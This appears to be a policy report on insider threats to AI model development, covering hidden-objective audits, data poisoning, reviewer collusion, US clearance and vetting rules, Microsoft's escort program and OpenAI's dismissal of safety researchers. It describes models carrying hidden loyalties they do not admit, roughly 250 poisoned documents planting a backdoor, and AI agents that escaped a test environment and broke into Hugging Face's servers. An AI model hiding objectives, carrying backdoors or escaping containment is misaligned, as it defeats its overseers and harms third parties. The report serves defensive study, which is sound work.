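In one such experiment, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. A customer of a hosted service has much the same access as the fourth team.

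Later work is a little more encouraging. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, including secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't admit when asked. An AI agent that investigated them did best with tools that question a model in many different ways without examining its inner workings. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior, and an insider would presumably choose a method that is hard to detect.

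In October 2025 another experiment, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 tampered documents could plant a fault in models of very different sizes. The largest model had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest but needed no more tampered documents. The fault only made the models produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and a loyalty would probably be harder to plant. Still, if an insider tampered with 250 documents in a huge data set, a check on a small random sample would probably miss them.

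### When the second person is an accomplice

Two-person authorization assumes that the second person is honest. Suppose 100 engineers are qualified to approve one another's changes and two of them are colluding. When one of the two submits a harmful change, a system that picks the reviewer at random from the other 99 will pick the accomplice about 1% of the time. If the engineer can choose the reviewer, she will pick her accomplice every time, and the rule will stop only people who act alone.

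Assigning reviewers at random works only if engineers can't repeat the draw. If one in 100 reviewers is her accomplice, an engineer who can withdraw and resubmit a change 69 times has about an even chance of getting that reviewer at least once. The system should therefore keep the same reviewer for a resubmitted change and record each withdrawal.

Choosing reviewers at random is less effective on classified government projects, because few people may have the clearance to review the work. If a project has only five qualified engineers and two are colluding, a reviewer drawn at random to check one colluder's work will be the other colluder one time in four. The developer could require a third person's approval, or the agency could supply its own reviewer.

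With 100 engineers, collusion matters less than the quality of the review. If an honest reviewer spots a well-hidden fault 60% of the time, the fault gets through about 41% of the time under random assignment, and the accomplice accounts for only one percentage point of that. A reviewer from another team may also understand the code less well than a close colleague would, so a developer that assigns reviewers at random has to give them enough time to learn it. Anthropic has not explained how it chooses the second person for access to weights.

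### The cost in research speed

In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs. The company said its changes to code review had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped to review routine changes. Stricter measures would slow work more. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments, largely to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It has not published the measurements.

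Developers resist reviewing every change because reviews take up engineers' time. As a rough estimate, if 100 engineers each make five changes a week and a careful review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours a week. That is the full working time of four engineers, or 4% of the total, not counting time spent waiting for approval. If AI tools let the same engineers produce ten times as many changes, careful human review would take the full working time of about 42 of them.

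Few developers would accept that, so AI will probably do most of the reviewing. A reviewing model can read every change and doesn't get tired, but anyone who tampers with it can weaken the review of everything else. Developers could reserve careful human review for changes to that model, the weights, the filters and the training data for sensitive customers. For the surveillance model, a second engineer would check a sample of Baker's examples, which might delay delivery by a few days but would barely affect the rest of the company.

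## Clearances, continuous vetting and escorted access: what governments require of contractors

Anthropic and its competitors chose most of their access controls themselves and can relax them, but a company that handles US classified information has less freedom. The government decides which companies and employees may see that information, and it requires employers to keep monitoring those employees afterward. Suppose an AI developer wants to send an engineer called Evans to an intelligence agency to help install a model on a classified network. The government must first clear the developer, and then Evans.

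Most of the rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). The regulation exists to protect secrets, so a security clearance is a judgment about whether someone will keep them. It is only weak evidence of how well that person will build a model.

### Clearing the company

A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a developer for a facility clearance, because the developer can't apply by itself. The developer must be a US entity with a record of lawful conduct, and it must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. It must also appoint a senior manager with ultimate authority over the site, a security officer, and an official who runs its insider-threat program. These officials need clearances of their own, though one person may fill more than one post.

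Other executives and major owners who can influence classified work need clearances too, unless the government lets the company exclude them from classified information. The board must then declare that the excluded person holds no position that would let them harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A developer would struggle to say that honestly about a research director who decides how to train the model it is selling.

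The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. It asks whether a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct the company in a way that could expose secrets or "adversely affect performance of a classified contract". The second possibility is one of the few places where Part 117 covers the quality of the work as well as secrecy.

The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner's shares carry no right to a board seat, a board resolution barring that owner from classified information may be enough. If the owner has a seat but not control, the company may need an agreement that puts a cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to accept a minority of board seats or hand its voting rights to cleared Americans. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money from state-backed funds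 in the Gulf, but a small stake need not prevent a clearance under these rules.

This review covers a company's owners and lenders and has little to do with its engineers' nationality. Anthropic already had its Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon cited the company's foreign employees as a danger. Part 117 keeps foreign employees away from classified work but does not limit how many a cleared company may hire.

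### Clearing the engineer

Evans's employer has to show that she needs access to classified information for a particular contract. It must keep such requests to a minimum, and the rule forbids using them "to establish a cache of cleared employees". Evans then proves her citizenship with original documents. A colleague who is not a US citizen could get limited access only in rare cases, when he has urgently needed skills that no available American has. Even then he could not see Top Secret or intelligence information, so he could not join her project.

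An applicant for a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about their jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Their employer may check that the form is complete but may not use the answers for anything else. The form asks whether the applicant has ever served at least a year in prison, so it would have been hard for the Akhter twins to hide the convictions that Opexus missed. Government investigators check the answers, and some agencies add a polygraph test. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of these investigations, says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). A DCSA official described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human.

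Officials judge the results against 13 adjudicative guidelines, which took effect in their current form in 2017. Eight of them could easily matter to an AI engineer:

| Guideline | What officials look for | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | Support for espionage, sabotage or violence against the government | Helping a group that plans to attack a data center used by the military |
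| Foreign influence | People or property abroad that someone could use to apply pressure | Parents who live under an authoritarian government |
| Foreign preference | Acts that put another country's interests first | Working secretly for another state's AI program |
| Finances | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Heavy borrowing against company shares that then lose value |
| Drugs | Use that is illegal under federal law | Cannabis, which California permits |
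| Outside activities | Work for foreign organizations | Advising an AI company abroad |
| Use of information technology | Breaking into systems or evading their rules | Getting around an employer's security controls |
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty, including on the form | Leaving out any of the above |

The other five cover sexual behavior, alcohol, psychological conditions, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. No single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. Officials consider how serious and recent the problem was and whether the applicant was open about it, but any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

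Suppose Evans once signed a petition against her employer's military contracts. The allegiance guideline concerns support for hostile acts, so a lawful petition should not count against her. She may not trust an investigator to agree, and might not sign the next one.

None of the guidelines covers whether an applicant thinks the project is right. Baker, who quietly supplies poor training examples, could have no debts, no foreign relatives and a clean record, and he would probably get a clearance if he applied. An investigator could ask about his opinions, but someone who planned to deceive his employer would readily lie about them.

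### Reporting and continuous vetting

Once Evans has a clearance, her employer must report anything it learns that casts doubt on her ability to protect secrets or suggests that she is an insider threat. It must not report rumor or innuendo. It must also report suspicious approaches to her by people of any nationality. Courts have protected contractors from defamation claims over reports that the rules require.

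A cleared company's broadest duty is to tell the FBI promptly about actual, probable or possible sabotage or espionage at any of its locations. This includes the fault Clark planted in a model, even if she has no clearance. But the company can report only what it knows about, and Part 117 does not require it to inspect unclassified code for faults.

One reporting duty could discourage employees from refusing work openly. If Evans decides that she no longer wants access to classified information, her employer must tell the government and pass on her reason. Part 117 lists this duty separately from adverse information, and it has harmless uses, such as closing a clearance that nobody needs. But an engineer who wants to leave a surveillance project on grounds of conscience would learn that her objection was going into a government file. She might invent a family reason, or stay and say nothing.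 The employer could make this less likely by moving her to work she accepts before she feels she has to give up access.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders only every five to ten years, depending on the clearance level, and could easily miss an arrest or bankruptcy in between. Continuous vetting replaces those reviews with automated, ongoing checks of criminal, financial and other records. 32 CFR Part 117 still defines an older version, "continuous evaluation", which supplemented the periodic reviews. An alert from continuous vetting starts an inquiry but does not by itself end anyone's clearance. If the government suspends an employee's eligibility, the employer must immediately cut off that person's access to classified information.

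These checks find events that leave an official record, including some of the stresses in the critical-path model of insider risk, such as a sudden debt. A quarrel with a manager or a growing conviction that the agency is misusing the AI model leaves no such record, so the government still depends on the employer to notice and report it.

When an employer fails to report a concern, the government can remain unaware of a serious danger. On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Weeks earlier, he had told police that people were following him and using a machine to keep him awake. His employer knew something was wrong and briefly withdrew his access, but never told the government. DCSA's *Insider Threat* traces contractors' current duties to that shooting.

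### The insider-threat program

The federal programs behind those duties are older. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which made agencies with access to classified networks set up insider-threat programs. The following year a White House memorandum required them to monitor and audit what people do on those networks, according to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019).

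Contractors got their own requirements in May 2016, and the government began checking whether they complied that December. Under the current rule, *§ 117.7 Procedures* in the eCFR, a cleared company must "gather, integrate, and report" information that may point to an insider threat. In practice, the official in charge must be able to combine records from different departments, because a disciplinary warning, a late-night visit and a large download might each look harmless to the department that recorded it.

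Before cleared employees get access, and every year after that, the company trains them to recognize and report warning signs. It inspects its own program at least annually, and the senior manager certifies the results to the government in writing. Government reviewers can arrive unannounced. Employees have hotlines for reporting security problems without going through the company, although the rule encourages them to use company channels.

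Evans is watched most closely on the classified network. User activity monitoring means recording and analyzing what identified people do there. Standards from 2014 require agencies to be able to log keystrokes, capture screens, read the contents of email and chat, keep copies of files, and attribute all of it to a particular person. NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* explains to nuclear companies that the minimum standards apply to any classified computer system.

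This monitoring is good at catching theft of the kind Manning committed, and it also helps against some tampering. If Evans changed the model's system prompt on the classified network, investigators could see what she typed and when. They would have no comparable record of how her colleagues trained the model before it arrived.

### Where the rules stop

Part 117 defines an insider as "cleared contractor personnel" with authorized access to government or contractor resources. Most of the people who train a model have no clearance, because they work in the developer's own offices and see nothing classified. Neither Baker nor Clark is an insider under this definition. Part 117 also defines an insider threat narrowly, as harm to national security. Harm to the contractor's own information counts only where it affects the duty to protect classified information.

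The rule usually does not cover outside firms that label data either. A subcontract that requires no access to classified information is not a "classified contract", so the requirements do not pass down to the subcontractor.

| Stage of the model's life | Who does the work | Does the contractor program cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labeling ordinary data | Engineers and outside labelers | Usually not |
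| Training the weights | The developer's engineers | Only those with clearances |
| Further training on classified data | Cleared engineers | Yes |
| Installation on a classified network | Evans and other cleared contractors | Yes |
| Daily use by the agency | Government employees | No, but the agency must have its own program |

Evans is therefore closely monitored while she installs a model that hundreds of unmonitored people may have helped to build. Another gap is that no directive requires user activity monitoring on unclassified government systems, according to Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*. These systems include GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal.

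The narrow scope makes sense for a rule about secrets. A company that makes submarine bolts doesn't need to clear every machinist, because the Navy can test the bolts. Testing is a weaker safeguard for a general-purpose model, since a customer's tests can miss a rare fault or mediocre work.

To close the gap, the government could require controls on the work itself, such as a second person's review of code and training data. These controls do not depend on citizenship, and they would catch some honest mistakes too. Requiring clearances for everyone who trains a model would be a poor alternative, because it would exclude most of the foreign citizens on whom AI research depends and subject thousands of people to intrusive checks that barely address deliberate underperformance.

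### Ten spies among ten thousand

Screening large numbers of people also produces false alarms. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered a hypothetical case in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a fairly accurate polygraph test. Examiners can set the threshold low to catch more spies or high to flag fewer innocent people.

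| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | About 1 in 200 |
| Set to spare most innocent people | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | About 1 in 20 |

With the low threshold, 1,606 people fail the test, of whom eight, or about 0.5%, are spies. As with grievances about work, most of the people flagged are innocent, even though the test wrongly fails only 16% of innocent people. The high threshold reduces the false alarms to 39 but misses eight of the ten spies.

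A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose investigators give everyone who failed the first test a second one that also catches 80% of spies and wrongly fails 16% of innocent people. On average, about 6 spies and 256 innocent employees would fail both, so roughly one in 41 of those people would be a spy. But an anxious person may fail two polygraph tests for the same reason, and a trained spy may pass both. Ana Montes, one of the insiders whom Pistillo and colleagues list, passed a polygraph test in 1994 while spying for Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

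Supporters of the polygraph argue that it deters spies and prompts confessions. It could do both even if it is inaccurate, as long as people believe it works, so these effects do not show that a failed test is good evidence against anyone.

Continuous vetting produces more useful alerts because an arrest record can be checked. But an arrest record doesn't show that the person is a threat, so an employer that treats every alert as an accusation will lose good people.

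### Microsoft's digital escorts

The government can also let people without clearances do technical work under the supervision of someone who has one. In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, supervised by cleared Americans called "digital escorts". The systems held sensitive data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

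The Pentagon required people who handled such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, but much of Microsoft's technical staff was abroad. Indy Crowley, the program manager who dealt with federal officials, said the officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud. He thought this would cost too much and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

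An engineer in China would open a repair request, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. On a video call, the engineer would briefly describe the job and send the commands, which the escort would then paste into the government's system. DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, defended the practice by saying that foreign experts had no "hands-on access", ProPublica reported. This was literally true, but an escort who pasted in a harmful command would cause the same damage as an engineer who entered it directly.

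Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One job advertisement from a Microsoft contractor offered pay from $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. An escort who worked for that contractor said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these interactions a month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

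Escorts could still stop an engineer from viewing passwords or customer data, and Erickson said their presence ensured "a recording and a witness". Microsoft also kept logs and had an internal process for reviewing requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, considered the remaining risk minimal. The contractor's escort was confident that someone would eventually discover a malicious update but did not know whether they would find it before it did damage.

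Escorts' clearances had been accepted in place of technical competence, although federal guidance on maintenance already recommended both. An escort who can judge an expert's commands needs much of the expert's skill and will expect similar pay, so hiring qualified escorts would have lost Microsoft much of the saving that made the arrangement attractive. The same problem can weaken two-person authorization at an AI developer if the second person approves changes without understanding them.

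Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer in China used the system to attack the United States. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that". Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but top Pentagon officials said they had not known. The copy of Microsoft's security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. ProPublica found that engineers in China had also helped maintain systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

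Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of the first report. In August, Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit, according to ProPublica. In September, the Pentagon issued new rules that bar personnel from adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise, ProPublica reported. Logs must identify the escort and the worker being escorted, give their countries of origin, and record every command and changed setting.

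In December 2025 Congress put the ban into law for people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and required the Pentagon to brief its defense committees on how well the controls work. The Pentagon did not reply when ProPublica asked that month about the investigation and the audit. Engineers from other foreign countries may still work under escort. Hegseth had written in July that no foreign engineer should ever have access, but the Pentagon later said the risk might be acceptable depending on the country.

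Escorts would be less useful for installing a new AI model than for repairing a firewall. A qualified escort can read a short script and object to it. An escort can also confirm a new model's digital signature, but nobody can tell whether the model has a hidden fault by reading its billions of weights. For that, the customer has to rely on the developer's controls during training and on its own tests.

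### New duties for AI suppliers

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, the law that banned the Chinese engineers, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it uses. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains that the standards will become requirements in relevant procurement contracts. They could therefore apply to a developer whose contract involves no classified information.

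AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* refers to insider threats in a passage about risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which does not include a supplier's engineers. The same passage requires the Pentagon to cover all relevant aspects of AI security, so officials could still write contract terms on who may change training data or weights. Whether the act closes the gap in Part 117 depends on those terms.

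Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA gave the Pentagon 180 days from the act's passage in December 2025 to write a security policy for its AI systems, and required a report by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. That guidance could help against an employee recruited by a foreign service, but it is not aimed at an engineer acting on her own convictions. Kraus also questions how strictly the Pentagon will apply the act's safety provisions, because the department's AI strategy describes moving too slowly as the greater danger.

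Export controls can restrict foreign employees even where no government secrets are involved. Under a long-standing rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has asylum. The 2026 export directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affects the company's staff only if it covers such releases and not just customers abroad. If it does, Anthropic has to keep some of its researchers away from the controlled technology or get permission for them to use it.

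### Britain and China

Britain also grades its checks by the sensitivity of the work. Employers confirm the identity, recent employment and basic criminal record of people who will work for the government, and a central vetting service handles the higher levels. Security Check, the usual level for regular access to secret material, includes credit and security service records. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to top secret material, adds a long, very personal interview. Applicants normally need several years' residence in the UK, but many posts don't require citizenship, so a foreign engineer has a better chance of clearance there than in the United States. China reportedly restricts movement as well as access. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, and The Information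 reported the next month that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had to hand over their passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign intelligence services to meet researchers and for rivals to hire them, but also for unhappy researchers to leave. Most of the known objectors at American developers ended their disputes by resigning.

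## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers: security rules and people who raise concerns

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. They say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. The case did not arise from government work, and nobody has publicly accused the three of harming a customer. But an OpenAI engineer who objected to a Pentagon contract and discussed it with an outsider would face the same information rules and probably the same investigators.

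### Two accounts of the dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later let two nonprofits examine its records of the attack for six days. They were Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for their investigation, and Balesni also worked on the company's response. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Outsiders were already complaining about access. On September 9, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

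When the Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on October 1, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the researchers published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership, in which they wrote that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They also denied being the source of The Information's story about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor.

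Each researcher described a different reason for being fired. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. He got nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied ever doing. Wang said she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

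OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo from a research leader "strongly" endorsed the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models open to monitoring and continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

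These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told METR more than OpenAI had authorized. Wang explained why she still had access to the mailbox, but her explanation leaves open whether she used it after she stopped recruiting. OpenAI has published no finding specific enough to check. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect privacy or avoid a lawsuit, so this lack of detail is weak evidence of a pretext. It is harder to see why the company would not give the three researchers a written explanation, if Korbak is right that he received none.

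More details came out in October. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 29 letter in which 20 House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of November 13, and no reply from OpenAI has become public.

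An employee's use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking, because people who value privacy use them too. The messages are also deleted automatically, so neither the company nor the employee has a record that could settle the dispute.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner says he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, an account Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. Later the company dismissed a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and that she called the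 accusation "absolutely false".

This apparent pattern also has an innocent explanation. Safety researchers talk to outside experts and disagree with management more than most engineers do, so even a company that enforced its information rules fairly would end up firing some critics.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Whether the three count as whistleblowers depends partly on whom they told. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) cites Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who said California protects employees who report to the government or inside their own company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organization, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one.

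California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reasonably believes an employer is breaking the law. SB 53, a state law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, adds protection for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", which means roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

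An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that a protected report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

Korbak and Balesni would probably qualify as covered staff. The list of permitted recipients includes the California attorney general but not METR. The attorney general's office issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the same week as the firings and sued the company in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". A researcher would have had a strong claim to protection for taking evidence of that to the state,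 but almost none for taking it to METR without permission.

The list of recipients is arguably too short. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (covered in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, whereas many AI risks involve nothing illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to reach regulators, the company's board and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Such an organization might well understand a technical warning better than a state lawyer would. But a private group is not publicly accountable for keeping secrets, and someone would have to decide which groups qualify.

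Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would give federal protection to employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety or national security. It would cover only reports made to federal officials, to Congress or internally, so a disclosure to METR would still be unprotected. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

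A federal law already protects employees of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors, with or without a security clearance, from retaliation for reporting a violation of law related to a contract, gross waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, or someone at their own company responsible for investigating misconduct. If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and can go to court if about seven months pass without relief.

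This law would help Baker if he had evidence that a military customer was breaking the law. But it does not apply to disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies, including those inside the Pentagon such as the National Security Agency (NSA).

Employees of intelligence contractors had no comparable protection in 2013, when Edward Snowden, one of them, gave NSA documents to journalists. In January 2018, Congress prohibited retaliation against them for lawful disclosures to a short list of officials. But it left enforcement to the president, so an engineer fired for such a disclosure has no clear right to sue.

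### An unlawful use on a classified network

Suppose Evans, the cleared engineer who installs a model for an intelligence agency, notices that analysts are using it to search Americans' private messages without the court approval the law requires. Her employer cannot see what happens on the agency's network, so she may be the only person from the company who knows.

| Whom Evans tells | May she include classified details? | Does the law protect her job? |
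|---|---|---|
| A supervisor cleared for the project | Yes | Probably |
| An uncleared executive, or her employer's anonymous hotline | No | Perhaps, for unclassified facts |
| The agency's inspector general, or the one for all intelligence agencies | Yes, by secure means | Yes, on paper |
| The House or Senate intelligence committee | Yes, after certain steps | Yes, on paper |
| The California attorney general | No | Perhaps, for unclassified facts |
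| METR, a journalist or an uncleared colleague | No | No |

A cleared supervisor is the quickest person to ask, and might know of a court order that Evans has never seen. But a supervisor may have an interest in keeping the contract, and if the agency is breaking the law, the developer's managers can do little except complain or withdraw. Evans needs only a reasonable belief to qualify for protection, even if she turns out to be wrong.

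The inspector general can investigate. If Evans wants her complaint to reach Congress, the usual procedure gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, she can approach the committees herself, but she must first give notice and follow instructions for handling classified information. She may hire a lawyer, but she can discuss classified details only if the government has cleared that lawyer to hear them.

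This route can fail. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress received it only after the dispute became public.

The procedure also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, which matters more to most objectors at AI developers. If a court has approved the searches, Evans has nothing to report, however wrong she thinks they are. An "any lawful use" term in a contract has a similar effect, because an engineer can report the customer's use as a breach only if it is illegal. If the contract included the supplier's own limits, she could also tell her employer when the customer crossed one. An engineer who objects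 to a lawful use can refuse the work or resign.

SB 53 gives Evans little help because illegal searches of messages are not a catastrophic risk as the law defines one, and the definition expressly excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Using the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires could even get her into trouble, since typing classified details into an ordinary company web form is a security violation. A developer with classified contracts should therefore tell its cleared staff, before they start, which inspector general covers their project and how to contact that office securely.

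### Dissent as a warning sign

Critics say insider-threat programs teach people to see disagreement as a danger. In a Pentagon training exercise that HuffPost publicized in 2013, trainees were supposed to rate a fictional employee called Hema a high threat. Her warning signs included visiting family abroad and speaking openly about her unhappiness with US foreign policy. Employees who take such a course may learn to hide their objections, as they might after an employer has punished protesters.

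Wang made a similar argument about OpenAI. She wrote that its message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI may not have intended that message, but colleagues who do not know which rule the three broke cannot tell which conversations are safe. The cautious ones will avoid all of them, including those the company wants. A vague explanation probably deters more lawful speech than a severe but specific one would.

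Security officials reply that a leak does the same damage whatever its motive. If a well-meaning researcher sends model designs to a friend at a nonprofit, a foreign intelligence service can steal them from the friend's laptop. The researcher also can't judge the harm alone, because a detail that looks harmless may be useful to someone who already has the related information. A company that excused leaks by sincere people would have to excuse many, since nearly everyone who leaks can offer a good reason.

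This is a sound argument for a disclosure rule, but it does not justify treating opinions as evidence that someone has broken the rule. In the OpenAI case, the suspicion reportedly concerned specific chats with a specific outsider, which is a better reason to investigate than someone's views. The three researchers still believe that their views were the real reason, and OpenAI can do little to persuade them otherwise while it keeps the investigation's findings secret.

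Officials also say that trusted channels and separate investigators address the concern. The executive order behind the federal programs already forbids using them to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. The case of Thomas Drake, an NSA official, shows why some employees doubt such assurances. Drake cooperated with the Pentagon inspector general's inquiry into a wasteful NSA program. He later spoke to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. They dropped all ten the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Officials can fairly point out that the charges resulted from his contact with the reporter rather than the inspector general, but that may not reassure a colleague deciding whether to speak up.

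Surveys suggest that workers often report wrongdoing and fairly often face retaliation for it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, found that 69% of American workers who saw misconduct in 2017 reported it, and 44% of those who reported it said they faced retaliation. In its 2020 survey, the figures were 86% and 79%. Reporting and retaliation rose together, which is hard to square with the idea that retaliation simply silences people, but a jump that large more likely reflects a change in how people answered the survey than in how employers behaved. In 2010, about a third of federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report told the Merit Systems Protection Board that they had faced reprisals or threats.

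These are employees' own accounts, and none of the surveys specifically covers AI developers or classified projects. They also do not compare workplaces with and without insider-threat programs, so the claim that monitoring itself makes employees hide their dissent is plausible but unmeasured. The evidence that internal reports benefit a company is stronger. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports to hotlines at US public companies and found that firms with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. When a hotline receives few reports, it may be because employees don't trust it.

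Keeping investigators separate from the people who receive employees' concerns is difficult in practice. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety, an executive to whom a safety researcher might take a concern, told him he was fired. OpenAI has not said who ran the investigation or whether anyone independent reviewed it. A developer could have its security team establish what information left the company, and let someone who reports to the board decide whether the disclosure was lawful and what the penalty should be. The employee should get the specific finding in writing and a chance to answer it. This would slow some dismissals, but the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime.

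The investigators would also need a rule for protected contacts, since a lawful report and a leak leave similar traces. When a search finds signs of a report to an inspector general, Congress or the attorney general, the security team should stop searching and hand the matter to a lawyer outside the project's management.

Anonymity is hard to preserve on a small classified project. If only five engineers could have seen the misuse, a manager who learns of a complaint has only five people to suspect. An inspector general can protect the source by examining the system as part of a routine audit, so that nobody on the project learns there was a complaint.
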